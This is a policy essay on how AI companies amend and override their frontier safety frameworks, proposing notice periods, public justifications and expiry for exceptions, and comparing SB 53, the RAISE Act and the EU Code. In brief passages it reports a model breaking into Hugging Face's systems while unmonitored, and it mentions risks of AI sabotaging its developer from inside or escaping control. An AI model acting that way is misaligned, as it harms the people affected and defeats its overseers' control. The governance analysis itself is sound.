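In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reports that OpenAI paused certain frontier training. That is less than halting development, but OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and the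 pause was a step toward the halt required at that level.

OpenAI was also rewriting the rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A competitor that skips such monitoring avoids that overhead, and this kind of pressure might lead a company to use a competitor clause. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement, so the competitor clause may change before the company uses it.

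Anthropic had already taken the same route in February, when it dropped its commitment to pause, which removed most of the need for an exception. A company has little reason to admit breaking a rule if it can change the rule instead.

### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, thinks that invoking the old exception would have done more harm than good. In its wording, METR assumed that a company would know when its work had stopped being safe. Karnofsky argues that the evidence is usually ambiguous, so a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince anyone that it is high.

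In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if a company declared an emergency on such evidence, nobody would be alarmed, and its rivals would learn that a developer can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient, without consequences. He preferred to change the policy openly beforehand.

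Williams and Freund also prefer the rewrite, partly for a different reason. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little risk even when that wasn't true. They also doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause the same reaction as a pause, which they consider a credible signal that a company takes the danger seriously.

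The grey zone, where a company is unsure whether its work is still safe, is a good argument against METR's wording. Such a company can't honestly state that its work is no longer safe, so if only that statement counts as invoking the clause, the company will never invoke it. But it can truthfully say that it cannot show the release to be safe, as the imaginary company does in its notice, and most executives would still be reluctant to publish that.

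Disclosure can also be useful even if it alarms no one, because outsiders can use it to count how often each company makes exceptions, check whether its predictions about rivals came true, and see whether its temporary exceptions ended. A legislator deciding whether voluntary commitments are enough would learn a lot from knowing that a company had made six exceptions in a year.

The dispute over Anthropic's research speed shows how a public record builds up. Readers can now compare Anthropic's August estimate with METR's review of it and Anthropic's November announcement, and judge how much to trust the company's next estimate.

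Karnofsky has described a similar effect inside Anthropic. After the company published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff who discussed changing them often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. That put some pressure on staff to avoid changes that would increase risk.

I find it harder to answer the worry that publishing an exception will encourage rivals to make their own. It may well do so, and more than a secret exception would, at least until someone found out. Requiring a company to name who approved the exception, publish their disagreements and set an end date makes the example less attractive to follow, but doesn't remove the problem.

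### Calling it something else

A company that admits to releasing a model it can't show to be safe may frighten customers and give evidence to anyone who later sues it. It therefore has a strong incentive to call the decision something other than an override, and the current frameworks make this fairly easy.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore help an OpenAI model pass the ordinary assessment. OpenAI would not have formally adjusted its requirements, so it would have no adjustment to acknowledge. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but not to reveal whether management rejected the group's advice.

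Google DeepMind likewise considers rivals' models in its ordinary decisions about acceptable risk, and doesn't promise to announce when those models change a decision. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends for a dangerous model if similar models elsewhere are no better protected. Anthropic has to make its disclosures about competitors only if it determines that the industry-wide risk is high. When the level of risk is unclear, a company can avoid such disclosures by saying it hasn't made that determination.

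A company can also argue about what the rule means. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, OpenAI answered that the requirement didn't apply. If OpenAI was wrong, it overrode its framework without calling the decision an override.

Even a confirmed breach may stay private. Anthropic will promptly tell its board about a breach that involves a material safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public. OpenAI promises to investigate and correct breaches, but doesn't mention telling the public.

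The best remedy is to require the company to publish a justification whenever a model triggers an alarm and the company releases it before it passes the safeguards test. This duty would apply whether the company called the decision an exception, an interpretation or a mistake.

### What can stay confidential?

Some details should stay out of the notice. A full account of how the outside team broke the safeguards would give attackers instructions, and the company may have received its evidence about a rival in confidence. OpenAI lets itself redact or summarise its safety disclosures "where necessary", for example to protect intellectual property or safety. That wording sets no minimum for what must be published, so a company could use it to cut a justification to one sentence.

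A better rule would list what the company can never redact. The list could include the text of the rule, the approvers' names, the end date and the overall risk estimates, since these would help an attacker very little. Attackers can still learn from even a bare notice that the model is worth trying. That is a drawback of publishing, but also a reason to reconsider the release.

The terms of METR's November review offer a useful model for handling redactions. They allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. If the people who approve an exception had the same right, readers would know whether the published reasons were the ones that had persuaded the approvers.

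### Adding a duty to publish

The version below adds a public justification to the invented clause. It keeps the earlier definitions, so the approvers are still the trust and the outside reviewer.

> If a model sets off an alarm, we will apply the required safeguards before deployment, unless the approvers grant an exception and we publish a justification. We may update this policy. The **justification** quotes this rule and states that we are not meeting it. It gives all our reasons, including commercial ones, and the evidence for them. It estimates how much risk the model adds compared with a world without generative AI, and how much it adds to the risk from other companies' models. It names the approvers, gives any estimate of theirs that differs from ours, and states when the exception ends. We publish it at least three days before deployment and send it the same day to every employee,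 our board and the government body responsible for AI safety. We may leave out details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets, but we mark each omission, and the approvers state publicly whether they relied on the omitted details. We never leave out the rule, our reasons, the risk estimates, the approvers' names or the end date. If we learn that we have deployed a model in breach of this rule, for whatever reason, we publish the same information within seven days, including who made the decision.

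Three days' notice gives employees and officials a chance to object before the release. That might be too long in a real emergency, so a drafter could let the approvers shorten it. The duty to report breaches is weaker because the company has to discover the breach and admit it. Staff who report problems and outside reviewers who check compliance would make both more likely.

The company can still avoid publishing anything. Its policy includes the line "We may update this policy," so it can relax the rule first, and a model that meets the relaxed rule needs no exception.

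## How much notice should an amendment need, and when should a framework expire?

A company promises very little if it can change a rule just when the rule would apply. Suppose a model sets off the imaginary company's alarm on Monday. The company could raise the alarm score on Tuesday and release the model on Wednesday without an exception or a justification.

Companies need to be able to amend their frameworks, but a drafter can still control how soon a change takes effect and which models it covers.

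### What the companies promise now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can all amend their frameworks without waiting. OpenAI has two documents with different rules, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote the second to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

| Document | Who decides on a change | When the company has to publish it | Scheduled review of the text |
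|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 | The board, after consulting the LTBT | On or before the day it takes effect | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | No rule | At least once a year |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI's legal staff oversee the process, and two boards or their committees see material changes | Within 30 days of the update, for material changes | At least every 12 months |
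| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review it | No rule | At least once a year, or sooner if its adequacy is in serious doubt |

The minimum notice at Anthropic is therefore zero days. OpenAI's legal document apparently allows it to publish a change 30 days after making it. The Preparedness Framework has no publication rule, even though OpenAI (2026) wrote when it introduced the legal document in May that the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

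All three companies keep change logs, but the logs vary in quality. Anthropic usually explains why it made a change. Google DeepMind describes version 3.1 of its framework in six short lines, such as "Included more detail on our risk management process", and gives only dates for the three earlier versions. Each log is also the company's own summary of what changed. Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 of the RSP "mostly clarificatory", although they included the new baseline for its AI research threshold. A published comparison that marks every added and deleted word would let readers judge the changes for themselves, and any word processor can produce one.

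Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic keeps past editions online, so anyone can compare the original wording of a goal with a later one. It also says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it, and its Risk Reports have to discuss changed and missed goals. For its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises only to keep the current version online and to log the differences between versions.

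### Eight days in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of the RSP. The changelog lists one change, to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets how well Anthropic must protect the weights of a level 3 model from theft. Until then, the only attackers the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for or under pressure from a government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

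Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, than through theft, and added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

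The second reason is fairly convincing, but the first has a gap. An employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix that with an update, as it can with a jailbreak. The theft is less likely if few people could carry it out, but it would be just as harmful. Anthropic may have had a good answer to this, but the public could not ask for it before the change took effect.

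The timing invites a harsher criticism, that Anthropic lowered a standard just before it first had to meet it. In the log, Anthropic explains why it considered the old standard unnecessary but doesn't say whether it could have met it. The change could be innocent, because a company about to apply a standard for the first time will read it more closely and may discover that part of it makes little sense. Outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a standard for that reason or because it was going to fail to meet it.

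A 30-day notice period would have delayed the change until 13 June, so the old standard would have applied to Claude Opus 4 for its first 22 days. A 60-day period would have extended that to 52 days. If Anthropic already met the old standard, waiting would have been almost no burden. Otherwise, it would have had to improve its security, postpone the release or admit a breach.

Anthropic could also have proposed the change earlier. If it had included the new insider rule in version 2.1, published on 31 March, a 30-day notice would have ended three weeks before the release. The main benefit of a notice period is probably that it pushes a company to look for problems in its rules before a particular model's release depends on how they are resolved.

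### Astra and the missing standard

In the other case, a company changed its practices a great deal and left its framework alone.

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it defined a Critical level for cybersecurity but described safeguards only for the High level below it. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The only rule for the Critical level was to halt development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met "a Critical standard". OpenAI wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

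Astra was the model that reached the level. OpenAI announced its first suspicions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), gave its conclusion in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced the release in *Safety overview* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. |
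| 18 August | It said it would "evolve" the framework and described new rules for isolating and monitoring models. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was on hold, but some work on Astra continued under the new controls. |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run. |
| 1 September | It concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. |
| 3 September | It released the model as GPT-6 Astra. |

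As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. The framework link in *Path to Astra* led to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the April 2025 text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November post on its website, describes its use of sandboxes, monitoring and other safeguards but is not a new framework. So OpenAI released its first Critical model under the April 2025 framework, which it had expected to update before the release.

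OpenAI can argue that it followed the old text anyway. It paused much of the work, specified stricter controls, and resumed each piece once it met them. But that argument is hard to check, because the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard, either in the framework or elsewhere. OpenAI came closest to stating a standard in *Path to Astra*, where it wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" certain kinds of misuse and be able to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other layers of protection behind those refusals, but the post doesn't give a minimum acceptable score.

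A notice period alone would have made no difference, because OpenAI did not amend its framework. The framework would also have needed a rule that a missing standard counts as specified only once the company has added it to the text. Adding the standard would then be an amendment that loosens the framework, even though it adds requirements, because the company has to stop while the standard is missing and can continue once it exists, however weak it is.

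Suppose OpenAI had been under such a rule and had published a Critical standard on 7 August. With 30 days' notice, the standard would have taken effect on 6 September, three days after the actual release. With 60 days' notice, it would have taken effect on 6 October, about a month after the release. If OpenAI had needed until 18 August to write the standard, the release would have been delayed by two weeks with 30 days' notice and about six weeks with 60. The halt would also have covered training, including the run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, and that might have hurt the company more than the late release.

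The delay would have let security researchers ask what refusal rate OpenAI required, and why, while the answer could still affect the release. OpenAI could have avoided the delay by writing the standard earlier, since it had almost sixteen months between publishing the framework and suspecting that Astra was Critical.

### How long is long enough?

Few people in AI safety appear to advocate notice periods, and no length is standard. METR asked in 2023 how a company would prevent rushed or opaque changes, which points towards a notice period, but it didn't give a number of days. For comparison, most new US federal regulations can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication, and agencies often give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a draft.

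The notice period for amending a safety framework should be longer than the time between the first sign that a model is dangerous and its planned release. Otherwise a company can wait for the test results, announce a looser rule and still launch on schedule. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first announcement about it. On that timeline, 14 days' notice would have been far too short and 30 days only just long enough, which favours a period closer to 60 days.

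A long notice period is harder to combine with frequent amendments. Anthropic published five versions of the RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026, at intervals of 27 to 43 days. If every change had needed 60 days' notice, version 3.1, published on 2 April, would have taken effect on 1 June. By then Anthropic would have published two more versions, so readers would have had to follow one version in force and two waiting to take effect. Anthropic could have avoided some of this overlap by publishing minor changes together every few months, which would have made the policy easier to follow anyway.

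A notice period is of little use unless someone reads the proposal and the company considers their comments. US agencies generally have to respond to significant comments on a draft regulation, and a court can strike the regulation down if they don't. A company has no such duty unless it creates one, which it could do by promising to publish the comments it receives along with a reply to the main objections. Answering every comment would be impractical, especially now that anyone can generate thousands of them with AI, but a company could commit to answering objections from its outside reviewers and its own staff.

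Public comment would have suited the May 2025 change well. A commenter could have asked in one sentence about an employee posting the weights online, and Anthropic could have answered in a paragraph or changed its mind.

### Which version applies to a model already in testing?

A company can plan around any fixed notice period. If it expects a model due in September to cause trouble under the current rule, it can announce a looser one in June. Barring companies from loosening a rule when a model is close to the rule's threshold addresses this more directly.

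Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why notice might matter. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach by adding a second baseline. Its August estimate of just under a doubling was based on models from 15 July, one week after the change.

Anthropic changed the wording because of a case someone had raised, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace of progress stays constant. Under the earlier wording, this could have counted as a doubling, because progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that it should not count, since the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration, and in this case progress might continue at the same pace. That is reasonable, but a company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could have given the same reason, and the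 timing of the change makes it harder for Anthropic to show that this was not its motive.

With 30 days' notice, the older wording would still have applied on 15 July. Anthropic might well have reached the same conclusion under that wording, and readers would have had less reason to be suspicious.

The simplest approach is to judge each model by the version of the framework in force when the company registered its tests. Stricter rules can apply to every model immediately, but looser ones apply only to future models, whose performance the company still knows little about. The drawback is that if an old rule turns out to be a mistake, the company has to follow it for one more model or ask the approvers for an exception. That seems acceptable, since the approvers can consider the mistake and the model together.

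A vaguer rule, such as "no loosening when a model is near a threshold", would be much weaker because the company would decide what "near" means, and could do so after seeing the results.

### Tightening should not have to wait

Requiring notice for every amendment could delay urgent safety measures. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. After an incident like that, a 60-day notice period would delay a monitoring requirement without benefiting anyone.

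A notice period doesn't stop a company from adding safeguards, because a framework only sets a minimum. OpenAI, for example, extended its monitoring in August without amending its framework. But a company should also be able to make a new safeguard binding immediately, soon after an incident, while its managers agree on it. The obvious solution is to require notice only for amendments that loosen the framework.

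US administrative law has the opposite exception, which generally lets an agency lift a restriction without the 30-day wait. That wait gives people time to prepare for new duties, so they don't need it when a restriction is removed. The wait in a safety framework is meant to protect people outside the company, who need warning when the company loosens its own commitments.

It can be hard to say which amendments loosen a framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP listed five changes. One required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report, which is stricter. Another had it share the fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. That is looser, but Anthropic argued that some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Reports could also describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier, which is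 looser too, but Anthropic expected this to make the reports more thorough.

A change should require notice if the new text would let the company do anything that the old text forbade, or skip anything that it required. Each change should be tested separately, because a company that could label the whole package an improvement would never have to give notice. Under this test, the smaller circle of employees and the earlier date would both need notice, even if they are good ideas. A harmless change would sometimes wait 60 days for no benefit, but few harmless changes are urgent.

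Occasionally a company will need to loosen a rule urgently. It can use the exception procedure, which is quicker than an amendment and affects only one model rather than every later model as well.

### Review or expiry?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to review their frameworks at least once a year. A periodic review leaves every rule in place unless the company changes it, whereas a sunset clause ends any rule or exception that the company does not renew.

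A periodic review is therefore a safe but weak default for safeguards. OpenAI's framework is dated 15 April 2025, so a review was due by April 2026. OpenAI would have kept its promise even if it had held the review, changed nothing and told nobody. Google DeepMind has updated its framework every seven to nine months, more often than it promises to review it. It will also review the framework early if it has reason to believe that the text is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. Early reviews are useful because a yearly schedule is slow for a field in which a model can go from first suspicion to release in four weeks.

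A sunset clause can end a safeguard without anyone voting to remove it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If a company's safeguards expired the same way, it could weaken its framework by doing nothing and would have no amendment to announce or defend.

The same default favours caution when it applies to an exception, because if nobody acts, the exception ends and the ordinary rule applies again. People who want to keep the exception have to make their case again, when they can no longer rely on the original emergency and others can check whether their predictions came true.

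Renewal can become a formality. In 2001 Congress gave several new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, and then made most of them permanent. Even lenient renewal ends some exceptions. If exceptions last 90 days and approvers renew 80 percent of them each time, about half (0.8³) are renewed three times and last nearly a year. Without an end date, all of them could last that long. Requiring new evidence for each renewal and limiting the number of renewals would end more of them.

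Scheduled expiry seems to have even fewer advocates in this field than notice periods. A company's permission to release new models under its framework could expire, but the framework itself should not, because that would leave the company with no rules. Similarly, in many countries a driver who misses a regular car inspection may not use the car on the road until it passes, while speed limits stay in force. An AI company that missed its yearly review would keep all its safeguards but could not release another dangerous model until it had completed the review and published the result, which would give it a commercial reason to finish on time.

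### Redrafting "We may update this policy"

The version below replaces the last sentence of the invented clause and adds an end date for exceptions. The earlier definitions still apply.

> If a model sets off an alarm, we will apply the required safeguards before deployment, unless the approvers grant an exception and we publish a justification. We may tighten this policy at any time, but may **loosen** it only after 60 days' **notice**. A change loosens the policy if it would let us do anything the current text forbids, or skip anything it requires. This includes withdrawing or replacing the policy, changing this paragraph, and supplying a missing standard that currently prevents us from going ahead. We assess each change separately, and the approvers decide doubtful cases. To give notice, we publish the old and new texts with every difference marked, our reasons, and a list of the models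 in training or awaiting release that the change could affect. Anyone may comment during the first 30 days. We publish our reply to the main objections at least 14 days before the change takes effect. If we have not adopted a change within 90 days of giving notice, we must give notice again. We keep every past version online. A looser rule does not apply to a model whose tests we first registered before the rule took effect. An exception ends after 90 days unless the approvers renew it on new evidence, which they may do at most twice. On the day it ends, we apply the required safeguards or withdraw the model. We review this policy every 12 months and publish the result. If we miss a review, all our rules stay in force, and we may not deploy any new model that sets off an alarm until we complete the review.

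The notice requirement has to cover changes to itself, or the company could delete the notice period and then loosen everything else without warning. The 90-day limit stops the company from announcing many looser rules in advance and keeping them in reserve until it needs one for a model.

Together, the notice period and the rule on registered tests put at least 90 days between the announcement of a looser rule and the end of training for the first model that can benefit from it. The company has to wait 60 days for the rule to take effect, then register the model's tests, and then wait at least 30 more days before it finishes training. By contrast, Anthropic adopted a looser security standard eight days before applying it.

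Companies may most dislike having to list the affected models, because the list could reveal a product before its launch. A company could use code names and still tell readers whether a change affects a nearly finished model. An empty list would be good evidence that the company isn't changing the rule to suit a particular release.

The strictest part is the limit on renewals, which caps every exception at 270 days. A company that still can't meet its own rule by then would have to withdraw the model, even if its customers depend on it, or publicly propose a looser rule for later models.

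The company could also ignore the paragraph and change the policy overnight. Anyone with a copy of the old text could prove that the company broke its promise, but whether it would face more than criticism depends on the law.

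## Which of these devices does the law now require?

California can now fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, and New York will be able to from January 2027. The EU's code of practice has many similar provisions. Under all three, a company must write a framework, follow it, review it regularly and explain any changes. None of them requires a company to get outside approval for an exception, set an end date for it, justify an override in public or give notice before loosening a rule.

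The California act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) has the full text. Its duty to have a framework applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act now has the same scope. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment made after the governor first signed the act cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

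The EU's AI Act is binding, but the code that spells out its duties is optional. A company can sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or show compliance with the Act in another way. Signing does not conclusively prove compliance. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says these include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls.

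The table compares these two texts with the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | Defines "catastrophic risk" and "deploy" | Same definitions, and the framework must go into "detail" | Has a glossary and a rule for interpreting unclear terms |
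| Criteria for acceptable risk | The company describes its approach to thresholds. | The company describes in detail how it handles thresholds. | The company justifies its criteria and uses them to decide whether to go ahead. |
| Outside assessment | Optional, but the company discloses how far it involved outsiders | Same | Required, with two exemptions |
| Following the framework | Required, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Required, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signatories commit to implementing it. |
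| Changes | For a material change, the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. | Same | For any change, the company logs how and why, and gives the AI Office the new text within five business days. |
| Review | At least once a year | Same | Every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt the framework or its own adherence |

### Which terms do the laws define?

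Both state acts define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. They exclude access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This definition is broader than the one the UK parliamentarians proposed to Google DeepMind, because it also covers private sales to businesses. A company could still call a public release an evaluation, as Google nearly did with its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it would have trouble convincing a court that hundreds of millions of free users were mainly testers.

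The acts also set the deadline that Google's promises lacked. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If Google released a model covered by SB 53 today and waited three weeks to publish anything about its safety, it would be breaking the law.

New York uses the same definition of "catastrophic risk" as California, and both acts count serious injuries as well as deaths towards the threshold of 50. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

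One exclusion in this definition affects arguments about marginal risk. A company may disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". The company can therefore discount information because it is in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. This resembles the redrafted clause's comparison with a world without generative AI. However, the exclusion only limits what a company can leave out when it assesses catastrophic risk. The company's framework can still allow weaker safeguards because a rival's are weak.

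Neither act defines the loose words that companies use in their own frameworks, such as "acceptable" and "appropriate". DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 also leaves its own term "material modification" undefined, although a company has to justify a change only if it is material. The RAISE Act leaves the term undefined too, but it creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act. That office could perhaps settle what counts as material and how much detail is enough.

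Under the EU Code's more general remedy, signatories accept that its commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks (the Code's term for the most serious dangers from the most advanced models). The AI Office can therefore reject an interpretation that fits the wording but defeats that purpose.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

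In all three places, the company sets its own standards. SB 53 requires it to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, but sets no minimum for any of them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could in effect write "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". Such a short answer would be harder to defend under the RAISE Act, which requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects, though the safeguards it describes could still be weak.

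New York's legislature passed a bill that went further. According to ARI, it would have required reasonable safeguards and obliged companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended act has no such rule.

The EU Code comes closer to fixing a standard in advance. A signatory has to set out and justify tiered criteria for acceptable risk, and describe in general terms which safeguards each tier would need. In Commitment 4, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces, the signatory promises to use those criteria to decide whether to go ahead. If the risk is not acceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. Neither state act contains a condition like this for releasing a model.

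A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. This is a weak form of pre-registration because a company will usually know most of its test results by then. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached the Critical level. It could have spent nearly two weeks writing criteria to fit its results and still met a two-week deadline. The Code sets this deadline in its rules on creating a framework, and its rules on updating one contain no similar wait.

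A more original requirement is that signatories estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions. If a company predicts 2029 and reaches that tier in 2027, the AI Office will have good reason to distrust its next forecast.

### What do outsiders have to check?

In California and New York, a company must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk and must disclose how much they were involved with each new model. It can comply by reporting that it used none.

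CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes, reports that California's legislature added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. An early version of New York's bill also required outside evaluation, but lawmakers dropped the requirement after fierce opposition.

The EU Code requires outside evaluation, but CSIS notes two exemptions. A company can skip it if the model is similar to one considered safe enough, or if the company can't find suitable experts. The second exemption could matter a great deal while METR and similar groups have more requests than they can handle. A company that starts looking for an evaluator in the week before a launch may well not find one.

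On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Auditors in Illinois will check whether companies comply with "their own standards", in the words of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). That should expose a company that skips a test it promised to run, but it will not help if the company never promised the test. Like Anthropic's yearly compliance review, an audit will usually come after a model is released.

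### A month to explain a change

SB 53 wouldn't stop the imaginary company from raising its alarm score the day before a release. The company would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, so the public might not learn of it until four weeks after the release.

A company must comply with its framework, but neither state act specifies which version applies after the company changes the framework and before it publishes the change. A court might hold the company to the last version it published, which would remove most of the advantage of amending the framework quietly. Until a court decides, a company can argue that the new version applies. Anthropic's promise to publish changes on or before the day they take effect is stricter than either act.

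EU signatories have to explain every update, so they can't avoid explaining a change by calling it immaterial. The AI Office also receives the full text within five business days, but the public might not see it, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only "as necessary".

The yearly reviews in California and New York need not lead to any change or published result. The EU version is more demanding. A signatory must list every instance since the last assessment in which it did not follow its framework, give the reasons, and plan how to fix any problem that could recur. Of the rules in these texts, this one comes closest to a record of overrides. But the measure on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates, and does not mention this assessment.

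None of the three texts has a sunset review, but New York has a similar mechanism. From 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and it loses its permission to do so if it doesn't renew the statement every two years. For now the statement covers little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The act lets the office decide what the statement must contain, so the office could ask for more.

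### Why vague promises are safer

When the law requires a company to follow its own framework, every exact promise in that framework becomes a legal risk. The redrafted clause from the previous sections contains at least a dozen promises that an outsider could check, such as 200 hours of testing by each team and a record filed 30 days before training ends. If the company has a 95 percent chance of keeping each of twelve promises in a given year, it has a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of breaking at least one. Under the original clause, which promises "appropriate safeguards", it would have almost no chance of a provable breach.

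Most such breaches would be minor. When Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024, it only had to explain itself. The same delay today could violate SB 53 if the deadline were in the company's legal framework. The company could not necessarily excuse the delay as an honest mistake, because SB 53 protects statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but not failures to follow the framework.

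The fine itself is unlikely to worry companies. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue, and the amount has to reflect how severe the violation was. A lawsuit could do much more harm through legal fees, the release of internal documents and lost trust. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to remove a number that its safety staff wanted to include.

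Audits could strengthen this incentive, because a company with a vaguer framework may get a cleaner report. An auditor can check whether two teams each spent 200 hours attacking a model, but would struggle to show that a company failed to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

But companies also have some reasons to be specific. New York requires detail, and EU signatories have promised that their frameworks will be "state-of-the-art". Vague words are also risky, because a court might read "appropriate" more strictly than the company did. A cautious lawyer might prefer an exact promise that is easy to keep, such as running at least one biology test per model. That promise would be clear enough to bind the company, but it wouldn't make anyone much safer.

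It is hard to show that the law has made any framework vaguer. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in October 2024, almost a year before California enacted SB 53. The companies have responded more visibly by writing a second document.

### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as incident response and outside expert input. OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also keeps its compliance framework separate from its RSP.

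Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legally required document lets a company set goals it isn't sure it can achieve. If every sentence of the RSP could lead to a fine, Anthropic's lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones. But the separation also lets a company keep its strongest promises in the document with the least legal force. OpenAI's rule that it must halt development at the Critical level, for example, comes from the voluntary Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke that rule, it could answer that its legal duties are in the other document.

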